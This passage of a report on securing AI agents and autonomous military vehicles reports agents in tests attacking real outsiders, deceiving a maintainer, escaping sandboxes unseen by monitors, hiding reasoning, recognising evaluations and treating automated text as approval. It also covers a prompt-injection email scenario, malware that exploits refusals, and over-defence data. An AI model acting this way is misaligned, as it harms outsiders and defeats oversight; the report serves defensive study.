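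ESET also found an attack that exploits language models' trained refusals. A Russia-aligned group used a malicious script against a target in Ukraine and added a passage to it on a subject that language models refuse to help with. The passage had no effect when the script ran. It was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET presents this as an attempt and gives no success rate, but the passage indicates that the group expected its target to use AI for defence.

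The danger depends on what the surrounding software does after a refusal. If it records "no threat found", the attacker has succeeded. It should instead mark the file as unexamined, keep it from running and send it to another tool or a person. Attackers may then try to exploit that rule too. According to the article, they could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. An operator who expects this will want a second automatic check that does not rely on a language model, so that people do not have to review every refused file.

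A malware scanner and the intelligence assistant that summarises captured papers both have to read dangerous material to do their jobs. The operator of either should ask the vendor for a version that will analyse forbidden subjects, and test that version on files that contain them.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

When the system is an agent, monitors can read its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from this and other evidence, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often use one advanced model to monitor another (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*,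 conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's measurements of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best result among models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do more work without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read.

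Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary use.

A third test used a monitor that saw an agent's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers told the agent to get out of a simulated restricted environment. In the environment with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused; with those included, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the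 most complicated actions.

Test results may also be a poor guide to behaviour in use. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2's reasoning included the possibility that it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them they were being monitored.

Work at OpenAI suggests that some of these changes come from the same training that makes models more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a team including Pachocki (2026) found that better initial training and some changes in architecture can let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes, as can training on text that other models produced. The team considers both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability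 but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. AISI also sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. These findings mostly concern agents that act against their operator's wishes, but an operator may depend on the same monitor to detect that a hostile document has taken control of an agent. An unchanged monitor that worked well on last year's model may miss more on this year's. The maintenance office should therefore repeat its tests whenever the vendor replaces the model, and count how many planted bad actions the monitor catches from the tool calls alone.

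## Restricting what an agent can do

Unlike monitoring, restricting an agent's permissions can stop an attack that nobody has detected. Security engineers have long built ordinary systems on least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its current task needs.

Kim and colleagues list seven ways designers can give an agent more or less freedom: the outside material it reads, the sensitive data it can reach, who decides the order of its steps, the actions it can take, its tools, its memory and its user interface. More freedom generally makes an agent more useful but also gives attackers more opportunities. An attacker can more easily divert an agent that plans its own steps than one whose developer fixed them in advance. The maintenance office could therefore make its agent much more secure by limiting it to fixed steps, one database and no memory between sessions.

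### One email, with and without restrictions

Suppose the sergeant asks the agent to read the week's emails from suppliers, update the delivery dates and email the new schedule to the hangar. Someone has broken into a supplier's account, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send a list of all open orders to an outside address. An adversary could use that list to work out which aircraft are short of parts.

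In the first case, the agent has all of the sergeant's rights and no other controls. The instruction enters the same sequence of tokens as the sergeant's request, and this time the model follows it. It looks up the open orders, which the sergeant is entitled to see, and proposes an email to the outside address, which the software sends. The agent then updates the dates, emails the schedule to the hangar and reports that it has finished, so the sergeant has no reason to suspect anything.

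Least privilege would have limited the loss. The task concerns only the orders mentioned in this week's emails, so the operator could issue credentials that give access only to those orders and expire when the task ends. The attacker would then get a handful of orders instead of all of them.

The agent needs the email tool to send the schedule, so the operator cannot remove it. But ordinary software can check each message before it goes out, and a rule could limit this agent to addresses on the base. The model still proposes the email the attacker wants, but the software rejects it.

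An agent may be able to leak data through tools other than email, since any tool that contacts an outside computer can send data to it. Network isolation covers all of these routes at once. If the agent's machine can connect only to the base's mail server and the order database, the office does not have to identify every tool that might leak data.

If the office needs the agent to write to suppliers, the software can hold each outgoing message until the sergeant approves it. The software should show the sergeant the recipient and attachment taken directly from the tool call, because an agent under the attacker's control could misdescribe the message.

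A cleverer attacker would break into a supplier's account first, then ask for the order list to be sent to that supplier. The office writes to the supplier every week, so the address is already approved and the sergeant sees a familiar name. A rule about recipients cannot stop this. The software also has to track where the order list came from and who is allowed to read it.

### Tracking where data came from

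*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that keeps such a record. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads the emails, so nothing in them can change the program. The second model reads the emails and picks out the items the program needs, such as a delivery date, but has no tools.

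Willison had earlier proposed a similar division, which protects the plan but not the values that go into it. If the program sends a document to "the address given in the email", whoever wrote the email can choose the address without changing the program.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, passes these labels on whenever it combines values. If it computes v from the inputs v₁ to vₙ, then

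readers(v) = readers(v₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(vₙ),

so only someone who may read all of the inputs may read the result. Suppose the sergeant and the hangar may read the order database, while the sergeant, the hangar and the supplier may read the supplier's email. The sergeant and the hangar may then read a schedule made from both, but the supplier may not. The interpreter checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. It would let the agent send the schedule to the hangar and refuse to send it to the supplier, even though the supplier's address is acceptable for other messages.

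The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workplaces, with 629 tests that combine those tasks with injected instructions. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with what the researchers call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a difference of about seven tasks.

"Provable" means that the interpreter will not make a call that the policy forbids, whatever the emails contain. The proof does not help if the policy is too loose. It also does not cover an email that gets the second model to write a misleading summary, which the researchers do not try to prevent.

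Some of the lost tasks are unavoidable under this design. If the sergeant asks the agent to do whatever the supplier's email requests, the first model cannot write the program, because it is not allowed to see the email. People want agents partly for jobs like this one. The software cannot distinguish an honest version of that request from a successful injection, since in both cases an outsider's email decides what the agent does.

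### Enforcing a written policy

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that leaves the agent as it is and puts a check between the model and its tools. The operator writes rules for each tool that allow or forbid a call when its arguments meet some condition. For the parts agent, one rule might allow changes only to an order's delivery date, and another might allow email only to addresses on the base.

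A rule can also specify what the software does after refusing a call, such as ending the task, asking the user, or returning an error so that the agent can try another way. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. The rules can change during a task, so an operator can forbid outgoing email once the agent has opened a restricted file.

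The first version of the paper reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. The revised version reports 0%, with the agent about as useful as before. This is a strong result for a simple mechanism, but the researchers wrote their rules for a benchmark whose tools and tasks they could inspect. The maintenance office would have to write its rules before it knew what an attacker would try. An adaptive attacker would look for something harmful that the rules allow, as the attacker with the supplier's account did. Progent checks the contents of a call but, unlike CaMeL, does not trace each value to its source.

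The researchers also had language models write the policies. This could save a lot of work, but its safety depends on when the model writes them. A model that drafts the rules from the sergeant's request alone has not yet read anything hostile. If it revises them after reading the emails, an email may cause it to loosen them. The office could automatically accept revisions that make the rules stricter and require a person to approve the rest.

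### The same policy in the prompt and in code

A less laborious option would be to put the policy in the system prompt and ask the model to follow it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches.

AIRGuard checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It lets outside material inform the agent but not authorise its actions. The parts agent can learn from a supplier's email that an engine pump will be late, for example, but the email cannot give it permission to send a file. AIRGuard translates each tool call into a standard form that lists the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it. It then compares this with a record of what the agent may do, on whose authority and for how long. Only a trusted source, such as the user or the organisation's policy, can grant authority, and a single step can narrow the authority given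 for the task but not widen it.

AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions. A high estimate can make the guard stricter, but a low one cannot permit an action that nobody authorised. The guard keeps a history so that it can react to a suspicious sequence, such as reading a password and then contacting an outside computer.

Qin and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a benchmark of 50 legitimate and 100 malicious tasks in areas such as finance, law and computer code. They put AIRGuard's policy in the prompt in one setting and had the guard enforce it in another.

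| Setting | Malicious tasks in which the attack succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Legitimate tasks with clear over-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% | 0% |
| Policy enforced at runtime | 4% | 75% | 6% |

The last column is the share of legitimate tasks in which a language model judged that the agent or guard had clearly refused legitimate work or mistaken it for an attack.

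Putting the policy in the prompt stopped five more attacks in 100, a difference small enough to be chance. Enforcing it stopped another 13, which is very unlikely to be chance. The price was 11 percentage points of completed work. Over-defence accounts for only about half of that, so the guard must also have made tasks fail in less obvious ways. (75% of 50 tasks is 37.5, so the completion figure probably involves averaging or partial credit.)

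The 4% may not apply to the maintenance office's emails from suppliers, because the malicious tasks are half direct and half indirect, and the comparison does not separate the two. The test was also static, with no adaptive attacker.

AIRGuard still depends partly on recognising danger. Qin and colleagues also tested it on AgentTrap, a second benchmark, in which many attacks arrive through add-ons and helper files. With two GPT models, 17 attacks succeeded, and in 11 of them AIRGuard had failed to identify the decisive action as dangerous. These actions looked like a normal part of the task, the rules on authority were too broad to exclude them, and the risk estimate did not flag them.

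### Agents that attacked outsiders during a test

All of these systems assume that someone is trying to mislead the agent, but an agent with too much access can be dangerous even when nobody is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned this in July 2026 from the incident mentioned earlier, in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes the incident.

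The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test how well models can carry out cyber attacks. It ran seven models, 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' classifiers to measure everything the models could do, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, though most of the activity came from one sustained effort by one agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the volunteer maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

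The agents did not break out of the isolated machines on which they ran, and none tried to attack the institute's own systems. But the isolation had one deliberate opening, an internet connection, which the agents used.

AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It is also unclear to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

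The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the network on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. The alert came from general network monitoring, because the institute had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warning that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

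Cautious outsiders stopped the worst attempts. One was the maintainer, and another was a member of the public who suspected a file and opened it only in a protected environment. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The institute had not planned to rely on these people, and they did not know they were part of its safety arrangements.

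On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified similar incidents, in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

### What the institute changed

AISI promised to make three changes before resuming the cyber evaluations it had paused. On 1 October it announced that it had made the changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work.

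One change was to tighten internet access. The institute had already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of treating it as the default. The agents needed the internet to fetch tools, so a list of approved websites might well have included GitHub, where programmers commonly download them. But the agents also carried out much of their unwanted activity on GitHub. A stricter rule could let agents download from a site but not post to it, or staff could download the tools beforehand and give the agents no internet connection.

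The institute also introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's limits. It reconsidered test design too, asking designers to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task and to limit in advance what it could do if it tried. Designers also check that each task can be solved in the way they intended.

A military unit that gives an agent a difficult job could also use these questions. If the parts agent cannot find a replacement pump through the approved suppliers, someone should already have decided what else it may try. The agent also needs a way to report failure to the sergeant, so that it does not keep searching for another route.

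### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether it would behave in the same way. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), this time language models simulated every website, person and computer that Astra dealt with, so it could not reach any real systems. The institute again switched off the classifiers meant to block cyber attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

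UK AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that it carried out a full attack on a software project outside the task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. These rates do not predict how often the released product would attack anyone, because its classifiers are normally on. UK AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

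The institute then stated more clearly that anything not listed was out of bounds. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49 (8%). Choosing the worst scenarios may exaggerate the improvement, but 8% is far below the 29.2% rate for all scenarios.

A written instruction therefore did much more here than in the AIRGuard comparison, probably because no other instruction contradicted it. The limits on Astra's task had been unclear, and stating them more clearly removed most of the ambiguity. An injected email adds a competing instruction, which a sentence in the prompt does not remove. Clear limits are worth writing in either case, since they take a few minutes. But an agent that attacks an outsider in 8% of runs still needs a barrier that works even when the agent disobeys.

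Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only possible reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Constantin reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that no person had written the message.

An operator can prevent this by keeping approval out of the conversation. The software should keep the action locked until an identified person approves it on a separate screen, and no text that reaches the model should be able to unlock it. Each approval should cover one exact action. If the sergeant approves an email to one supplier, the agent should not be able to change the attachment afterwards or reuse the approval. If nobody responds, the action should stay blocked.

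### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can do more harm than the attacks they prevent, particularly when the model is already fairly robust. On DTAP-150, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7% to 1%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 90% to 72%. ARGUS, a defence that checks whether trustworthy evidence supports an agent's decisions, also reduced attack success to 1%, but only 56% of tasks were completed. If the maintenance office, which handles 200 requests a day, had the same 18-percentage-point drop in completion, 36 more requests would fail each day. The office might accept that to protect the location of its aircraft, but probably not to protect the delivery dates of seat covers.

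Restricting an agent does not always make it complete fewer legitimate tasks. On AgentTrap, Qin and colleagues found that AIRGuard cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.3-codex from 63.7% to 9.9%, and the agent completed 94% of legitimate tasks with or without it. Much seems to depend on how well the policy fits the work. Some of AIRGuard's blocks were crude. In one attack, it refused to let the agent read a whole folder or run a helper script. This stopped the attack, but the agent then told the user that it could not complete the task.

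Fitting the rules closely to the job requires someone to write down what the job involves, which few offices have done. A rule such as "may update delivery dates" leaves out cases such as a supplier splitting one delivery into two, or a part arriving under a new number. If the rule is too narrow, staff will ask for exceptions, and after enough exceptions the agent may have most of its old access back. The office can find many of these cases by first running the rules in shadow mode, as it would a classifier, but it has to do this again when the agent gets a new tool. The guard must also be able to inspect every action, and Qin and colleagues note that some agent software hides the effects of a call inside the tool, where a guard cannot check them without structural changes.

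When a rule is hard to write, the office can require human approval and leave the decision until later, but each vague rule adds to the number of requests that somebody has to read. If the sergeant had to approve all 200 requests a day, at one minute each, the job would take more than three hours, and the sergeant would soon be clicking "yes" without reading them. The office would do better to hold for approval only messages to outsiders and unusually large changes of date, which might come to five a day. OWASP advises reserving approval for a few critical actions, which depends on having good rules for all the others.

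Even a well-fitted policy cannot stop the parts agent from writing a false delivery date. CaMeL would record that the date came from the supplier's email, which is the expected source of delivery dates, so the office needs to check whether the date is true. Software could compare the new date with the carrier's tracking record, or hold any change of more than two weeks until someone calls the supplier on a number already on file. It could also keep the old date so that a clerk can restore it if the pump arrives on the original day.

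## Runtime assurance for military vehicles and drones

Unlike a changed delivery date, a crash can't be undone. Checking each command against a fixed list of forbidden ones is also too weak for a vehicle, because a truck may already be going too fast to avoid a collision. Engineers handle this with runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when an untrusted controller brings the vehicle close to an unsafe state.

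Runtime assurance has saved at least one pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a May 2016 incident over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a human, but the same arrangement can guard against an AI pilot, because the monitor needs only the aircraft's predicted path and the maneuvers still available to the backup.

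### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has four parts besides the vehicle itself:

- The primary controller does the job well but is too complex to verify. It may be a neural network or a person.
- The backup controller does much less, such as braking or climbing, and engineers can verify it thoroughly.
- The monitor watches the vehicle's state and the primary controller's commands for signs of danger.
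- The decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the vehicle.

*S3A* (2012) sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists early uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that the approach becomes more important as more controllers include machine learning.

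Simplex is attractive because engineers do not have to prove anything about the neural network. Commercial aviation rules require evidence that the worst failures happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could show by flying. With Simplex, the proof covers only the simple parts, and it still holds after developers retrain the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost, new ways to fail and more for an attacker to target.

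### When to switch

Let x be the state of the vehicle, meaning its position, speed and anything else that affects its motion. Engineers first define the constraint set, which contains every state in which the vehicle is not currently breaking a rule. For two aircraft in formation, it might contain every state in which they are at least 30 metres apart.

A state can satisfy that rule and still be hopeless. If the aircraft are 31 metres apart and closing fast, no manoeuvre may be able to prevent a collision. Engineers therefore define a smaller safe set, S, which lies inside the constraint set and which the vehicle never leaves while the backup is in control:

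if x(t₀) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

Now let F(x, u) be the state one step after command u. At every step, the decision logic sends

- the primary controller's command u_p, if F(x, u_p) ∈ S;
- the backup's command, otherwise.

The primary controller keeps control only if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe after the primary's next command. A vehicle that starts in the safe set S can then never leave it, because the software checks that a command leads to a state in S before accepting it, and the backup's command leads to one by the definition of S. This guarantee does not depend on the quality of the primary controller, so it would hold even if an attacker had taken that controller over completely.

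### A truck and a wall

Suppose a driverless supply truck is heading for a wall at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. A state is therefore safe if the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b).

The monitor checks ten times a second. The truck is 43 metres from the wall when the primary controller, which has not recognised the wall, proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After a tenth of a second the truck would be 40.99 metres away at 20.2 m/s and would need 40.80 metres to stop, so the decision logic allows the command. The primary controller then proposes the same acceleration again, which would put the truck 38.96 metres away when it needs 41.62 metres to stop. The decision logic rejects the command and brakes, and the truck stops about 19 centimetres from the wall.

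That result depends on the brakes. If the road is wet and they slow the truck at only 4 m/s², it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Engineers therefore add a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the safe region by the most that the state could change in one step. A margin for wet roads has to be larger. With b = 4, the truck needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and it must also start braking that early on dry roads unless it can detect that they are dry.

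Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar case in simplified units, with a primary controller that always commanded full acceleration towards the obstacle. They compared Simplex, which switches abruptly to full braking, with filters that change the command only as much as safety requires. Both approaches kept the vehicle within similar limits on distance and speed, but the filters were slightly more conservative.

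The software also needs a rule for when to return control. If it does so as soon as the state is safe again, the truck may alternate between accelerating and braking several times a second, which wears out the machinery. Auto GCAS avoids this by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

### Safe sets for aircraft

The safe set for a fighter over mountains has no one-line formula like the truck's, so Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began and compares it with a stored terrain map. It starts the recovery if that path comes too close to the ground.

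A prediction covers only a limited time, so it has to end in a state that the vehicle can maintain indefinitely. A truck can stand still, a drone with rotors can often land, and a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, can fly in a safe circle. Small errors in the model and the measurements affect longer predicted paths more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that the switching rule can be only as good as engineers' description of the region from which the backup can recover.

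False alarms matter here as much as they do for classifiers. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions last. To find out what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights, they decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

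That balance is harder to strike in combat. Stopping is safe for a truck in a depot, but a truck that brakes for shadows while under fire endangers its cargo and everyone behind it. In these proofs, "safe" means only that the vehicle satisfies the constraints engineers wrote down.

### What an adversary changes

The proof uses x, the true state of the vehicle, but the monitor receives only measurements. Suppose an attacker makes the wall appear 10 metres farther away than it is. The truck from the example then begins to brake at a measured distance of 40.99 metres, when the real distance is 30.99 metres. It hits the wall at about 10 m/s, even though every calculation was correct and the verified backup worked as designed.

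An attacker may be able to mislead an autonomous vehicle without touching its software. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a pattern of black and white stripes could make an autonomous vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. The university says this could cause an unexpected manoeuvre or a collision.

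A second controller does not help if it uses the same false measurement as the first. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone design in which the complex controller and the safety controller both receive all the necessary sensor data. This makes sense when the danger is a software fault in the complex controller. But if an attacker causes the camera to produce false measurements, both controllers make the same mistake, much as two similar classifiers can miss the same attack.

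Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking the monitor's inputs, for example by confirming that each component is still sending signals and that each measurement lies in a reasonable range. These checks catch broken sensors but miss false readings that are plausible, such as a distance of 41 metres to a wall. Auto GCAS also refuses to start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible when failures are accidental, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft pull towards the ground. However, an attacker who can cause such a failure may be able to disable Auto GCAS.

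Comparing different kinds of sensor is more promising. A pattern that causes a false camera reading may have no effect on radar, and a large difference between the readings is a warning sign. The designer still has to decide what the truck does when the readings differ. If it always uses the shortest distance, an attacker has to falsify every sensor's reading to cause a crash but only one to make the truck stop. Averaging the readings would make it harder to stop the truck but easier to make it crash.

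If designers knew that no attack could shift a measurement by more than 10 metres, they could add 10 metres to the margin and restore the guarantee. The sensor's manufacturer can supply such a limit for accidental errors, but somebody has to attack the vehicle to find the limit for deliberate ones.

Attackers can also target the computer that runs the monitor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the safety guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision logic run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash can break the guarantee. *S3A* moves both onto a separate chip and has the decision logic watch the main computer's behaviour as well as the vehicle's motion. This protects the monitor from an intruder in the main computer, but it cannot correct a false distance reading.

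### SABER's tests of ground vehicles and drones

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme to develop defences against deceptive inputs. Its newer programme, *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is designed to attack autonomous military vehicles and drones under realistic conditions. It aims to build a model AI red team that can assess ground and air systems likely to enter service within one to three years.

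DARPA's reason for the programme is that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. These results may exaggerate the danger, since a printed pattern that works in good light may fail in dust or rain. They may also understate it. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes programme manager Nathaniel Bastian as saying that testers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors or data links.

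The plan has two nine-month exercises, which Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out for prospective contractors.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Main sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical, with thermal as an option |
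| Main measure | Average speed when driving itself | Share of missions completed |

The red team may combine physical objects, cyber attacks, electronic warfare and inputs designed to mislead AI, as long as the attack makes the vehicle's AI fail. Average speed is a useful measure for the ground vehicle because it reflects attacks that only make the vehicle hesitate, which a test that counted only crashes would miss.

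SABER also varies what the attackers know. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last presumably more limited than black-box. Results at several levels of access would help a commander more than one overall figure, because they would show how much an enemy gains by capturing and studying a vehicle. The red team will have to consider several sensors at once, and the exercises will examine how easily defenders notice the attacks. DARPA excludes language models and says that SABER covers vulnerability assessment but not defence.

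Bastian proposes to score the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C),

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a standard scale, and the weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle normally averages 10 m/s and manages 6 m/s under attack, P is 0.6. With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, R is about 1.9. If the team then halves its costs, R rises by about 19%, almost the 20% improvement that Bastian sets for the third experiment, although the vehicle is no slower than before. A reader who wants to know how vulnerable the vehicle is should therefore look at P separately. (For the drone, Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator of P. Taken literally, this would lower the score of a more successful attack, so the success rate under attack is probably what DARPA means.)

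The public record for 2026 includes contracts but apparently no test results. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes developing physical attacks and taking part in field tests. The lack of published results is weak evidence about how the vehicles performed, because contractors need DARPA's approval to publish and exercise participants need secret clearances.

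In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in test flights, with a human supervising (DARPA, 2026). The flights show that AI can fly the aircraft, but not how well it would cope with an enemy who tries to deceive it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test with a fixed set of decoys would not meet this standard. Systems that include AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and the services must watch for changes in a system's design or surroundings that make new tests necessary.

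The directive's guidelines aim to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. In the original 2012 version, the Federation of American Scientists reported, unintended engagements meant using force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including through excessive collateral damage. That version listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes.

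To limit such engagements, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Runtime assurance is well suited to enforcing limits on time and area. Software can check the time and a drone's position against these limits and turn the drone back while it still has room to turn. But the position may come from a signal that the enemy is spoofing. Checking time and position also can't establish whether a vehicle inside the area is a tank or an ambulance. That judgement comes from the same AI perception that the monitor is supposed to guard against.

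The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so the supply truck falls outside it. It may also change soon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Anyone planning a test should check which version is in force.

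### Why the method transfers poorly to language models

The truck's guarantee needed a measurable state, an equation for how that state changes, a written limit and a backup that works from every safe state. A language model that advises an intelligence officer has none of these in a usable form. The relevant state includes what the officer already believes and will do after reading the answer, and no equation predicts that. Even for vehicles, where engineers know the equations, Hobbs and colleagues warn that calculating a safe set can become intractable as the system grows more complex.

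The limit is even harder to define, because nobody can write down the set of texts that are safe to show this officer today. The same paragraph about an air-defence radar could help a planner or endanger a pilot, depending on who reads it and whether it is true. A developer can train a classifier to estimate the danger, but an estimate that is usually right cannot replace the condition d ≥ v²/(2b) in the proof.

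Stopping the model as a backup prevents further output, but it can't retract a sentence that someone has already read. To switch to this backup in time, the monitor would have to detect the last moment before an answer became harmful, which requires a safe set that nobody can define.

The nearest counterpart for an agent is action-level enforcement, such as the parts database's rule on quantities, where rejecting a change is a backup that always works. The guarantee covers changes to the database, but it does not extend to what the agent tells the sergeant or to the summaries and recommendations that armed forces want from language models.

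## Language models in military and intelligence systems

Armed forces already use language models for this kind of work, and some have begun to let them act through tools. Anthropic's Claude was the first model publicly known to run inside classified systems. According to Scientific American, it became available in late 2024 on a platform run by the software company Palantir. Since then, the US military has used Claude in its targeting software and started building agents to defend its networks, and NATO has tried out agents with OpenAI's help.

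### Current deployments and what they expose

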